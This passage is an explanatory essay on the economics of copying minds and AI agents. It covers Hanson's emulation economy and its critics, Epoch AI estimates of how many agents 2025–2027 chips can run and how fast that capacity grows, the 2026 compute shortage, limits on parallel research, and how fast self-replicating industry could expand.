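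The thrifty clan is an expansionist lineage, though it need not want territory or power over others. But if seizing hardware were more profitable than renting it, the same selection would favour clans that seized it, so the peaceful outcome depends on courts and police that can protect property.

### Karnofsky's Duplicator

Growth in Hanson's emulation economy comes mainly from more hardware and more workers. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes another source, new ideas, in *The Duplicator*. He imagines the machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies whoever walks into it. In his view, growth accelerated for most of history because more people had more ideas, better ideas raised output, and higher output paid for more people. This loop stopped when families in richer countries began to have fewer children, so that extra output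 made people richer instead of more numerous. The machine would restore the loop, because any spare output could buy another adult.

Hanson's example starts with 100 people who each produce one unit a year. Making one duplicate takes ten units of output. The 100 people have five ideas a year, which together raise productivity by 5 percent. The table continues the example, assuming that the number of ideas stays in proportion to the number of people. The last column shows the case with no ideas.

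| Year | Population | Output per person | Population without new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 5 | 151 | 1.25 | 146 |
| 10 | 302 | 2.01 | 236 |
| 15 | 1,085 | 5.93 | 380 |
| 18 | 8,941 | 45.2 | 505 |

For the first few years, the ideas have little effect on growth. By year 18, the population is growing more than fivefold in a year. Karnofsky doesn't take such a curve literally, since an economy would run out of energy or materials, but he thinks the economy could double every year or even every month before it reached those limits.

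The loop depends mainly on the assumption about ideas. Karnofsky acknowledges that ideas may get harder to find, and that the loop would then work only if the population grew faster than the difficulty. Hanson worries that large families of uploads would keep having the same ideas, which would make them less useful than the same number of different people. Karnofsky expects copies to specialise, so that one scientist's copies could follow up all the questions she never had time for. That seems right for experiments she has already thought of, but it is less certain that her copies would have ideas that would never occur to her.

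The historical evidence for the loop is also in doubt, for the reasons Garfinkel gives. Karnofsky says in *A note on historical economic growth* that the past data fit accelerating growth reasonably well, though ambiguously. Hanson gives innovation a smaller role, because ems can multiply without it.

### Caplan's criticisms

Caplan, who teaches at the same university as Hanson and often argues with him, made ten criticisms of the book. Most concern its language or its picture of daily life, but his most serious objection is to the one-month doubling time. He argued in Econlib that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow growth, that zoning laws alone could do so, and that people would have to take over any essential task that ems did badly. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate.

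Hanson replied that someone could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city that cleared the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered, also in Econlib, that an economy that doubles every month has to overcome "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". He put the chance of monthly doubling at one in a million, even if someone builds ems.

Hanson's reply answers the objection about zoning fairly well, because ems need only one country with permissive laws. It is weaker against shortages of ore, power or factory equipment, which would affect every country. Caplan's odds of one in a million still seem far too confident, given that growth rates have jumped before. But Caplan is right that Hanson has poor evidence for a doubling time of one month. An economy that doubled every two years would still confirm most of what Hanson says about copying.

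Caplan also asked why anyone would copy ordinary people. He expected employers to choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who never complain, so he thought most of the book's details about em life were wrong. Hanson answered in *My Questions For Bryan* that the population would still grow quickly and wages would still fall, whatever the ems' personalities. This seems correct, and Caplan's objection even strengthens the case for selection, because if he is right, employers as well as lenders would look for the most compliant minds.

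He expected such ems to be slaves, and argued that terror can motivate skilled workers who aren't free to quit, as it motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists. Hanson thinks slavery is possible but that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning ems. In the example above, an em's wage covers only its hardware and power, which a slave's owner would have to pay for anyway.

A further worry is that ems would take everything people own. Caplan estimated that even a 0.5 percent risk in each em generation would add up to about 40 percent a year, because ems could live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Hanson replied that he had offered only a reasonable hope that people would keep their property. He added that the age of em might last just a year or two, and that he could say little about what came after.

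A reader of the exchange, Bill Woolsey, asked why anyone would want so many ems. Malthus's farmers had large families because of sexual desire, but ems wouldn't multiply by accident. In the lawyer example, lenders have a motive to fund copies because each copy repays more than it costs. But someone has to buy the work, and Hanson replied that ems would mostly produce what ems need, such as computers, energy and cooling. This can continue only if the owners keep putting their profits into more hardware. Owners who spent their profits on themselves would slow the expansion, though over time they would own a shrinking share of the economy.

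### Laws on wages or copying

A government could try to keep em wages up by setting a legal minimum. In the example above, a minimum of $30,000 would limit the number of ems at work to 4 million, even after factories could supply hardware for 16 million at $15,000 each. Anyone who secretly ran another em and hired it out for slightly less than the legal wage would then make nearly $15,000 a year from it. The temptation would grow as hardware got cheaper, and a hidden em would need only a computer and a connection.

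Hanson therefore thinks that limits on copying could work only with strong surveillance and strong coordination between all countries, which would be hard to achieve. In 1994 he predicted that, without a world government or firm treaties, a ban would only delay uploads until some country allowed them. He preferred to tax uploads and their copies and give the money to the people who would otherwise lose out. A tax is easier to accept than a ban, but officials would still have to find the copies to tax them.

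### Trained models and their owners

Hanson expected ems to arrive while other kinds of AI were still less than halfway to human ability. By 2026 nobody had emulated a human brain, and companies were already selling the work of trained AI models. His 1998 growth model applies to both ems and trained models, because investors add machines until the last one earns just enough to cover its cost, whether the machines repay their own debts or investors own them outright.

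A trained model earns no wage, though. Customers pay its owner, and whether the price falls to the cost of hardware and power depends on how many owners sell equally good models. The clones of Hanson's lawyer undercut one another because each could decide to make more copies. If only one company has the best model, it can limit the number of copies and charge far more than they cost to run. Hanson expected some em clans to do this to recover the cost of training.

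Ems would stop making copies of themselves if they found life at the going wage not worth living. This limit does not apply to AI models, because an owner does not need a model's consent to copy it. Models also lack the leisure and retirement that ems would have, and the savings an em might use to pay for a copy of itself.

Selection therefore works differently on trained models than on ems. Thrift and a willingness to live on little can't help a model multiply, because it owns nothing to save or invest. A model with no tendency to seek copies of itself may run in millions of instances because customers like its work, and having that tendency would not get a model copied if its owner saw no profit in it. A lineage of such models can be expansionist only if its owner keeps buying hardware and running that model family on it. An em clan with savings could keep renting computers after its employers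 lost interest, whereas the owner of a trained model can stop every copy in its data centres and load a rival's model onto the same chips the same day.

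## AI agents on the chips of 2025 to 2027: how many can run, and how fast that number grows

The AI chips shipped between 2025 and 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the best models of 2026, according to an October 2026 estimate in *Economic impact of AI*, a collection by the research institute Epoch AI. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model that anyone can download, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion. A new agent takes almost no time to start, so these numbers can grow as fast as companies get chips. The capacity to run agents recently doubled in about five and a half months, while the Hutterite population took 17 years to double.

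### From memory to agents

Epoch calculated these figures from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor on an AI chip (Li and Bye 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*). Chipmakers can't get enough of this memory, so its supply determines how many chips they can make. Epoch converted the projected shipments for 2025 through 2027 into a number of Nvidia GB300 chips, then multiplied by the number of agents one GB300 can run. An agent here is one continuous session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

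Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test of how many agents a chip can run. The test replays recorded sessions of real coding agents and measures how many the system can serve at once while meeting speed targets. NVIDIA gives these targets as 20 and 60 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second for each agent. A GB300 can run 57.5 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*.

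Dividing 1.9 billion agents by 57.5 agents per chip gives about 33 million chips. The table uses that chip count to calculate the agents per chip for the top models, assuming Epoch relied on the same test.

| Step | Top models | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, counted as GB300s | about 33 million | about 33 million |
| Agents per chip | 1 to 5 | 57.5 |
| Agents at once | 33 to 171 million | 1.9 billion |
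| Full-time workers with the same weekly hours | 140 to 700 million | 8 billion |

In the last step, an agent that never stops covers the hours of 4.2 full-time employees, because a week has 168 hours and each employee works about 40 of them. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, fewer than the lowest figure in the bottom row.

Anyone can measure how fast DeepSeek's model runs, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't reveal how large theirs are. Epoch also used the cost of an hour of agent work, presumably because it couldn't test those models directly. That would help explain why the estimate for top models covers a fivefold range.

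### How agents share a rack of chips

All the agents on a rack can share one loaded copy of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Each agent needs additional memory only for what it has read and written so far.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the arithmetic for Kimi K2.6, another downloadable model, on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. To produce the next token, the rack has to move all the weights from memory to the processors, along with every agent's working memory. The time this takes for B agents is

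t = (W + B × C)/H

where W is the size of the weights (500 gigabytes), C is the working memory of one agent (about 0.28 gigabytes if it has 8,500 tokens in view) and H is the amount the rack can move in a second (576,000 gigabytes). A single agent gets a token every 0.87 milliseconds. With 800 agents on the rack, each gets one every 1.25 milliseconds. The first agent takes up most of the time, and the other 799 together add less than half as much again.

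This works only up to about 870 agents, because the processors also have to do the calculations for each agent, including those for the text it reads before it starts to write. Above that number, the calculations take longer than moving the data, and adding agents slows down the others. If every agent has to read 25,000 tokens instead of 8,000, the limit falls to about 130.

Real racks are slower than the formula implies. Epoch compared its predictions with 111 test runs and cut its estimate of the rack's output by more than a third. It then applied the reduced estimate to the 3.4 million chips of the two latest types that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. The last column of the table is Epoch's totals divided by 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed Epoch allowed for each user.

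| Tokens each agent has to read | Tokens written per second, all chips | Agents per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 168 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 50 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 4 |

An agent that fixes faults in a large program has to keep track of a lot of information at once, so it is closer to the bottom row. The carrying capacity, K, therefore depends on the task and the model as well as the number of chips. An owner who chooses a bigger model can run fewer agents on the same hardware, just as the Nuer's larger herds meant fewer people on the same pasture.

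Newer racks hold far more agents partly because they link more chips. In the DeepSeek test, an H200, an older Nvidia chip, ran only 1.4 agents, about a fortieth of the GB300's number, although it has roughly half as much memory. Nvidia attributes the gap to the link between the 72 GB300s in a rack. Kimi's weights would fill nearly half of the roughly 1,100 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H200s, but they take up only about 2.4 percent of the memory in a rack of 72 GB300s, which leaves much more room for agents.

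### What could make the number smaller

Epoch's total is what the hardware could support if every chip were installed and running agents, but installation takes time. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, serves as a common unit. If buyers take three months to get new chips working, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was in use by then. If they take six months, the figure is about 12 million.

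AI companies also need chips for research and training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between this work and running models for customers. To calculate possible revenue, Li and Bye assume that only 20 percent of the chips would do paid work. Applied to the figures above, that share gives 7 to 34 million agents, working as many hours as 28 to 144 million people.

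The number of agents put to work also depends on demand. Li and Bye calculate that this 20 percent would bring in between $2.6 and $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. The leading developers' revenue has been growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Li and Bye don't claim to know whether demand will catch up or there will be a glut of agents.

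But current prices won't last. Epoch AI found in another study that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or about thirteenfold a year. People will use cheaper agents for more work, but each agent will earn less, as in Hanson's economy, where copying continues until a worker earns only enough to pay for its hardware.

All these counts are rough. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* used a different method and estimated that OpenAI's hardware alone could run 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only work that AI could already do, so 7 million digital workers couldn't replace 7 million employees, because most jobs include tasks that AI still fails at.

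### How fast capacity grows

Epoch publishes several growth rates that are easy to confuse. The table gives each as a doubling time in years, which is 0.693 divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

| Quantity | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| World stock of AI computing power, 2025 | 3 times | 7.6 months |
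| 8-bit computing capacity, one year | 2.6 times | 8.7 months |
| Capacity to run agents, same year | 4.6 times | 5.5 months |
| Hutterites, 1874 to 1977 | 1.04 times | 17 years |
| United States, 1790 to 1860 | 1.03 times | 23 years |

The first figure, from October 2026, and the pair for one year, from November, are in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Quarterly sales add to the stock of chips roughly as births add to a population. The stock can grow faster than sales for a while if it starts out small. It has grown an average of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, partly because sales surged in 2023. It tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the computing power at the end of that year was less than a year old. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

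The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in that year, while eight-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because chips improved more at moving data than at calculating. Eight-bit capacity counts only the calculations chips can do per second, using low-precision numbers that are good enough for most AI work. The index Epoch uses to measure the capacity to run agents also accounts for memory and the links between chips. A rack has to fetch the weights and the agents' working memories for every token, so data transfer often limits how fast agents run while the processors have capacity to spare. With faster data transfer, each unit of computing capacity could run about 1.8 times as many agents as before.

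Epoch's estimate in May was lower, with the world's capacity to run a fixed model growing 3.4-fold a year, or doubling every 6.8 months. Memory speed was growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year, but Epoch expected computing power to become the limit eventually. The later figure also covers only one year. Some of that year's improvement came from linking many more chips in each rack, and it's not clear how often manufacturers can repeat that.

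A company can also use better hardware to run a bigger model instead of more agents. Unlike the farmers in the Malthusian valley, it can keep the number of agents constant and use all the gain to make them more capable.

Even the slowest rate in the top half of the table is more than twenty times the Hutterites' rate.

### Starting agents, moving chips and building them

If a rack already holds a model, starting another agent on it means opening another session, which takes seconds at most. An empty rack needs a few minutes to load the weights first. Once every rack is busy, a new agent has to replace an old one or slow down the rest.

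Moving a chip from one model to another is nearly as quick when one company controls both. The limit is then how much hardware the company has left to move. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. No supply of new chips grows that fast. If this work started with 1 percent of a company's chips, seven doublings would require more than all of them, even if the price of running an agent stayed the same.

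Moving chips from one model to another reduces the number of agents the first model can run. If a cloud company moved 1,000 GB300s from DeepSeek V4 Pro to a top model, DeepSeek's customers would lose 57,500 agents and the top model would gain between 1,000 and 5,000. The number of agents on those chips would fall by more than nine-tenths, although the company would presumably expect to earn more from the new ones.

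Contracts slow expansion when the chips belong to someone else. Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of the hardware they use, and rent most of it from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis belonging to its rival xAI. According to Epoch, Colossus 1 had the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and the full deal, which included part of a second data centre, could cost Anthropic up to $15 billion a year.

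Colossus 1 was about half of all the compute that xAI used at the end of 2025, and equal to about a quarter of Anthropic's. If nothing else had changed, the deal would have raised Anthropic's compute from about 1.9 times xAI's to 4.7 times. A people growing at the Hutterites' 4 percent a year would need about 22 years to gain that much on a neighbour whose numbers stayed constant. (Both companies were also adding other chips in 2026, and xAI was planning a large expansion next door.)

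Rome and the Nuer needed years to assimilate the people they took in, but a chip that ran xAI's model can run Anthropic's equally well as soon as the new weights have loaded. An army that seized a working data centre could also run its own model there, provided it had a trained model, electricity and people who knew how to operate the machines. The main technical obstacle is that Nvidia, Google and Amazon make different kinds of chips and engineers have to adapt a model's software to each, though Anthropic already rents all three.

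The same speed makes such gains easy to reverse. xAI could put its own model back on every chip in Colossus 1 the day the lease ended.

Building more hardware is much slower. In May 2025 CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said it took about three months to install new equipment after delivery, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. Installation is only the final step, and the factories that make the chips take years to build.

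### The shortage of spring 2026

For a few months in 2026, the world's most successful AI companies had more work than their chips could do. Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion about three months later. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, based largely on Wall Street Journal reporting, says that Anthropic's Claude was available to software developers 98.95 percent of the time over the 90 days to April 8. That is nearly 23 hours of failures, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99 percent that established cloud companies typically achieve. Some business customers moved to rivals.

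OpenAI announced it would close Sora, its video-making app, partly to free chips for coding and business products. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she spent much of her time looking for compute that would soon be available. OpenAI's service for developers was processing 15 billion tokens a minute by the end of March, up from 6 billion in October. GitHub put new limits on its coding assistant, and Anthropic adjusted how much its customers could use Claude in one session.

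The price of chip time also rose. An hour on one of Nvidia's newest chips went from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months, an increase of 48 percent. Epoch estimates that chip time became about 30 percent more expensive over the year to May.

Anthropic and OpenAI could copy their models for free, and customers were waiting to pay for more agents, but the companies rationed access because they had no more chips to run them on. Meanwhile, chip owners could raise their rents.

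It is less clear that the world as a whole had run out of capacity. Epoch estimated in May that demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, and that Nvidia's newest chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion, depending on how much text each request contained. Those ranges overlap, so there may still have been spare capacity for short requests. But OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their customers wanted long sessions with agents. Demand was also growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold. Software faults or other problems could also have caused the outages, so the rents are probably better evidence of scarcity.

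Anthropic temporarily doubled its usage limits during off-peak hours to spread the load, so it evidently had spare chips at night. An estimate that assumes agents work around the clock is too high if demand falls after working hours.

### How fast one company gains on the rest

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, according to Epoch, while the world's stock tripled. By the end of the year OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or roughly 11 percent of the 16 million or so in use worldwide. Given those growth rates, its share must have been about 8 percent a year earlier.

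Those growth factors correspond to continuous rates of 1.39 and 1.10 a year. Under the formula in the first section, only the difference of 0.29 affects shares. With that advantage, a company that starts with 1 percent of the world's compute needs about 16 years to reach half, compared with 230 years for a people expanding at the Nuer rate and 630 for a custom in New Guinea. It takes that long despite a doubling time of six months because OpenAI's rivals were growing almost as fast.

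In Epoch's example, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute, and their compute keeps growing fourfold a year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. The table compares this with a case in which everyone else's compute, rather than the world total, triples each year.

| Years | Share if the world total triples each year | Share if everyone else's compute triples each year |
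|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 25% |
| 2 | 36% | 31% |
| 3 | 47% | 37% |
| 4 | 63% | 44% |
| 5 | 84% | 51% |

In the middle column, the factories produce a set number of chips and the two companies take a growing share, so everyone else's stock would have to start shrinking before the end of the fifth year. In the last column, the factories make extra chips to fill the two companies' orders, so nobody else's stock has to shrink. Epoch expects the fast-growing companies either to slow down within a few years or to dominate the industry, unless production speeds up a great deal.

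A company with this kind of advantage over the world can still lose ground to a rival. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year by late 2026 and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents and OpenAI had 1.7 million. If compute grew at the same rates as spending, Anthropic would catch up with OpenAI in about 16 months. Even the starting figures are uncertain, with 90 percent ranges of 0.8 to 1.7 million for Anthropic and 1.3 to 2.2 million for OpenAI.

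Both companies fit the definition of an expansionist lineage, or at least own one. They spend most of the money they get from customers and investors on chips and models. All their rivals can copy models just as quickly, so neither company's advantage comes from faster copying.

### What more agents add

The number of agents a company runs is a poor measure of what it can do with them. OpenAI announced in 2026 that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours of agent time, equal to about 440 years of full-time work for one person. But these figures don't show whether 1,000 agents would have been enough.

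The futurist Ramez Naam raised this problem in a guest post on the blog Noahpinion. He argues that adding agents helps much more with getting through many problems quickly than with solving harder ones. In the experiments with larger teams, he finds that the ability to solve hard problems rises at best with the logarithm of the number of agents. If going from 10 agents to 100 adds five points to a test score, adding another five takes 1,000 agents. Sometimes the gains shrink even faster or stop.

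In another of his examples, token use per researcher at OpenAI had grown 124-fold, but each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If output rises as a power of input, this implies an exponent of about 0.1. At an exponent of 0.1, doubling output takes 1,024 times the input. The example isn't a clean test of parallel agents, because the extra tokens may have gone into longer sessions or better-checked code, and experiments need chips of their own.

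*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) gives a more general reason for doubt. A firm can make twice as many chairs by doubling all its inputs, but if two research teams write the same paper, the second copy is worth almost nothing. Agents that all run the same model seem especially likely to have the same ideas, a worry Hanson also raised about his emulated lawyers.

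Others expect far more from large numbers of automated researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can do all AI research, companies will be able to run vastly more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, which will make progress much faster. Naam describes its illustrative model as one in which twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. He adds that a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues goes further and assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

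Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a case between these extremes, in which researchers also need computing power for their experiments. It uses a standard economic formula for two inputs that can only partly replace each other. If both have equal weight, the amount of compute stays fixed, and the number of researchers grows n-fold, the speed of progress is multiplied by

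(0.5 + 0.5 × n^(−0.2))^(−5)

The exponent of −0.2 is one possible choice for how poorly the two inputs substitute for each other. With this exponent, the result can't exceed 32 however large n becomes, which is close to the thirtyfold limit that Forethought gives. The table compares this case with growth in proportion to the number of researchers and with an exponent of 0.1.

| Researchers multiplied by | Progress in proportion | With fixed compute | With an exponent of 0.1 |
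|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 times | 2.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 1,000 | 1,000 times | 10 times | 2 times |
| 1 million | 1 million times | 24 times | 4 times |

Naam's conclusion could be wrong. He says that there is less experimental data than he would like, and that the returns may change. The experiments also used current AI models, and later ones may be better at dividing up a problem and checking one another's work. The Navier–Stokes result shows that a very large group of agents can at least work on one hard question without interfering with one another too much. Still, the models that use proportional growth assume it, while Naam's measurements, though limited, point to much smaller gains.

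His argument matters less for work that divides easily. A thousand agents can answer about a thousand times as many customer letters as one, because nobody needs to combine the answers. This work also earns money to buy more chips, so a lineage could keep expanding as long as customers had more letters to send, even if its extra agents hardly helped with research.

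## How fast the hardware itself could multiply

A company that keeps all its chips busy can run more agents only if it gets more chips or fits more agents on each one. The growth rate of its agents is the sum of these two growth rates. If the number of chips grows at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year and the number of agents per chip at 0.3, the number of agents grows at 0.8 and doubles in about ten months.

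The amount of hardware is growing quickly, mainly because technology companies are spending a rising share of the world's income on it. That share can keep rising for only a few more years. Hardware could keep growing fast after that if machines could build more machines without human workers.

### What the companies spend

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft invested $410 billion in 2025 and planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, an increase of 77 percent, according to Tom's Hardware, which used Financial Times figures. The companies have kept to those plans so far. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and plans of $720 to $740 billion for the whole year.

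The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year. The table shows what would happen if the four companies' spending kept growing at 77 percent.

| Year | Spending | Share of today's world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2029 | $4 trillion | 3% |
| 2032 | $22 trillion | 19% |
| 2035 | $124 trillion | 103% |

Growth would have to slow well before 2035. The world invests about a quarter of its output in everything from houses to ships, and by 2033 the four companies would need more than all of that investment.

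Spending growth of 77 percent a year is a continuous rate of 0.57. World output grows at about 0.05 in money terms, so more than nine-tenths of the growth in spending comes from taking a larger share of that output. The population of Illinois grew in much the same way in the 1830s, by drawing people from elsewhere.

If the companies' budgets stopped growing, better chips would still add capacity. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that the price of computing halves roughly every two and a half years. On a fixed budget, computing capacity would eventually double at about that pace, far more slowly than the world's stock of AI computing power grew in 2025, when it tripled.

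The companies are already short of cash. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports that Alphabet spent more than it took in during the second quarter of 2026, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, and that the gap widened to $9 billion in the third quarter. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027, which would leave them about $163 billion short. Oracle, a smaller cloud company, expects its investment to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and then fall, according to *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026) from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

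### Memory, packaging and power

An AI chip needs an advanced processor, high-bandwidth memory and a packaging process that joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the advanced processors.

Taking production away from phones and laptops could, in principle, provide about eight times as many processors for AI. The same isn't possible for memory or packaging, because AI chips already use nearly all of both, so manufacturers have to build or convert factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that does most of the packaging, raised its capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, a little more than doubling it each year.

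Data centres also need buildings and electricity. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies delivered computing capacity late. The Business Times reports that shortages of advanced chips and data-centre power have persisted.

### Machines that build machines

Imagine an automated economy that can make everything it runs on, including robots, chips, factories and power stations. K is its total stock of this capital, and A is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. The owners reinvest a share s of the output, and a fraction d of the capital wears out each year. Then

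dK/dt = (sA − d)K

and the stock grows exponentially at the rate sA − d.

| Share reinvested (s) | Output per unit of capital (A) | Wear (d) | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | never |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.9 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 4.6 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 years |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 10 months |

Today's economy can't grow like this because A falls as capital outgrows the workforce. A second factory is of little use if nobody can work in it. According to Binder (2026), *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, this is why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, while most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could make their own workers, A would stay roughly constant until energy or materials ran short.

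### Estimates of the doubling time

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note, divides the growth of automated industry into three stages. At first, AI systems direct human workers, who might produce about ten times as much as they do now. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots. Eventually, machines on the scale of molecules take over, because small things are quicker to build.

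Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time of robots in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to run it. The first starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, factories that made only more factories would take about two years to produce their own value. They think AI management could cut this by a factor of two to four, and settle on a doubling time of about a year or less.

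The manufacturing figures give a value of 0.48 for A in the growth equation. With half the output reinvested and a tenth of the capital wearing out each year, the stock would take about five years to double. That falls to 1.7 years only if AI management doubles output per unit of capital. The one-year estimate therefore depends on both better management and reinvesting nearly all output.

Their other method asks how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot that worked day and night and matched the best workers might do six times as much, worth $240,000. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory, and a population that doubled so quickly would need new factories within weeks. After allowing for this and for cheaper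 labour, Davidson and Hadshar again arrive at about a year, though they trust this method less. (An appendix concludes with "a few years" instead.)

Binder uses more detailed data. The US government's input-output tables for 2017 record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry uses. He uses these tables to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if robots did the work. In his calculation, a shortage of electricity or steel would slow the whole expansion, whereas Davidson and Hadshar's first method treats all capital as interchangeable.

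Binder finds that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months, or about the 1.7 years in the table. Without fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years. He measures physical output because prices would change too much for GDP to be very informative.

The start would be slower, since hardly any of the robots exist yet. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but the current supply of precision gears, known as reducers, would limit it to about 500,000 a year. At the recent pace, manufacturers would reach that limit in about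 two and a half years, although Epoch expects the limit to rise.

All of this assumes that AI can do every job in mining, construction and manufacturing. Binder argues that a few missing skills would matter little. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. That seems plausible for simple tasks, but a former office worker can't quickly learn to repair a chip factory.

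### Why growth might speed up

Manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar guess from the records of other industries that the cost of making a robot would halve after the number of robots had doubled one to five times. The growth rate would then double.

Suppose the doubling time halves after every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. Even an endless series of doublings would fit within six years.

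Energy would eventually stop the number of robots from growing. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that Earth could support 100 trillion robots if each needed 100 watts, like a human body, and they could use 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. That is a billion times as many humanoids as have been made so far, or thirty doublings. By then, the doubling time would be a few hours under their middle assumption and less than a second under their most optimistic one.

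An extrapolation that has robots doubling in less than a second is clearly unreliable. Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on a comparison with living things. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks, so they suggest that machines could double in days or weeks at the fastest. But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, whereas machines would need chip factories to reproduce. The initial estimate of a year or two is much better supported. Hanson's monthly doubling would require big improvements in technology.

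### Output, wages and the supply of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens in the long run if computers can do all useful work and the supply of compute keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work includes producing food and energy or defending a country, while supplementary work includes crafts and live performance.

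He concludes that computers will eventually do all the bottleneck work, at least alongside people. When every task is a bottleneck, output is

Y = b × (Q + H)

where Q is the supply of compute, H is the amount of compute that could replace everyone's work, and b is what a unit of compute produces. Since H stays much the same while Q grows, output eventually grows at the same rate as compute.

A person's wage is then the value of the compute it would take to replace her. If replacing an engineer would take computers that could otherwise produce $50,000 a year, she earns $50,000 a year, and she will still earn that after the economy has doubled. Supplementary workers may keep their jobs, but they can't earn more than it would cost to automate their work. Total wages don't fall below their earlier level as long as compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, but they could if the owners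 of AI bid up the price of land or energy.

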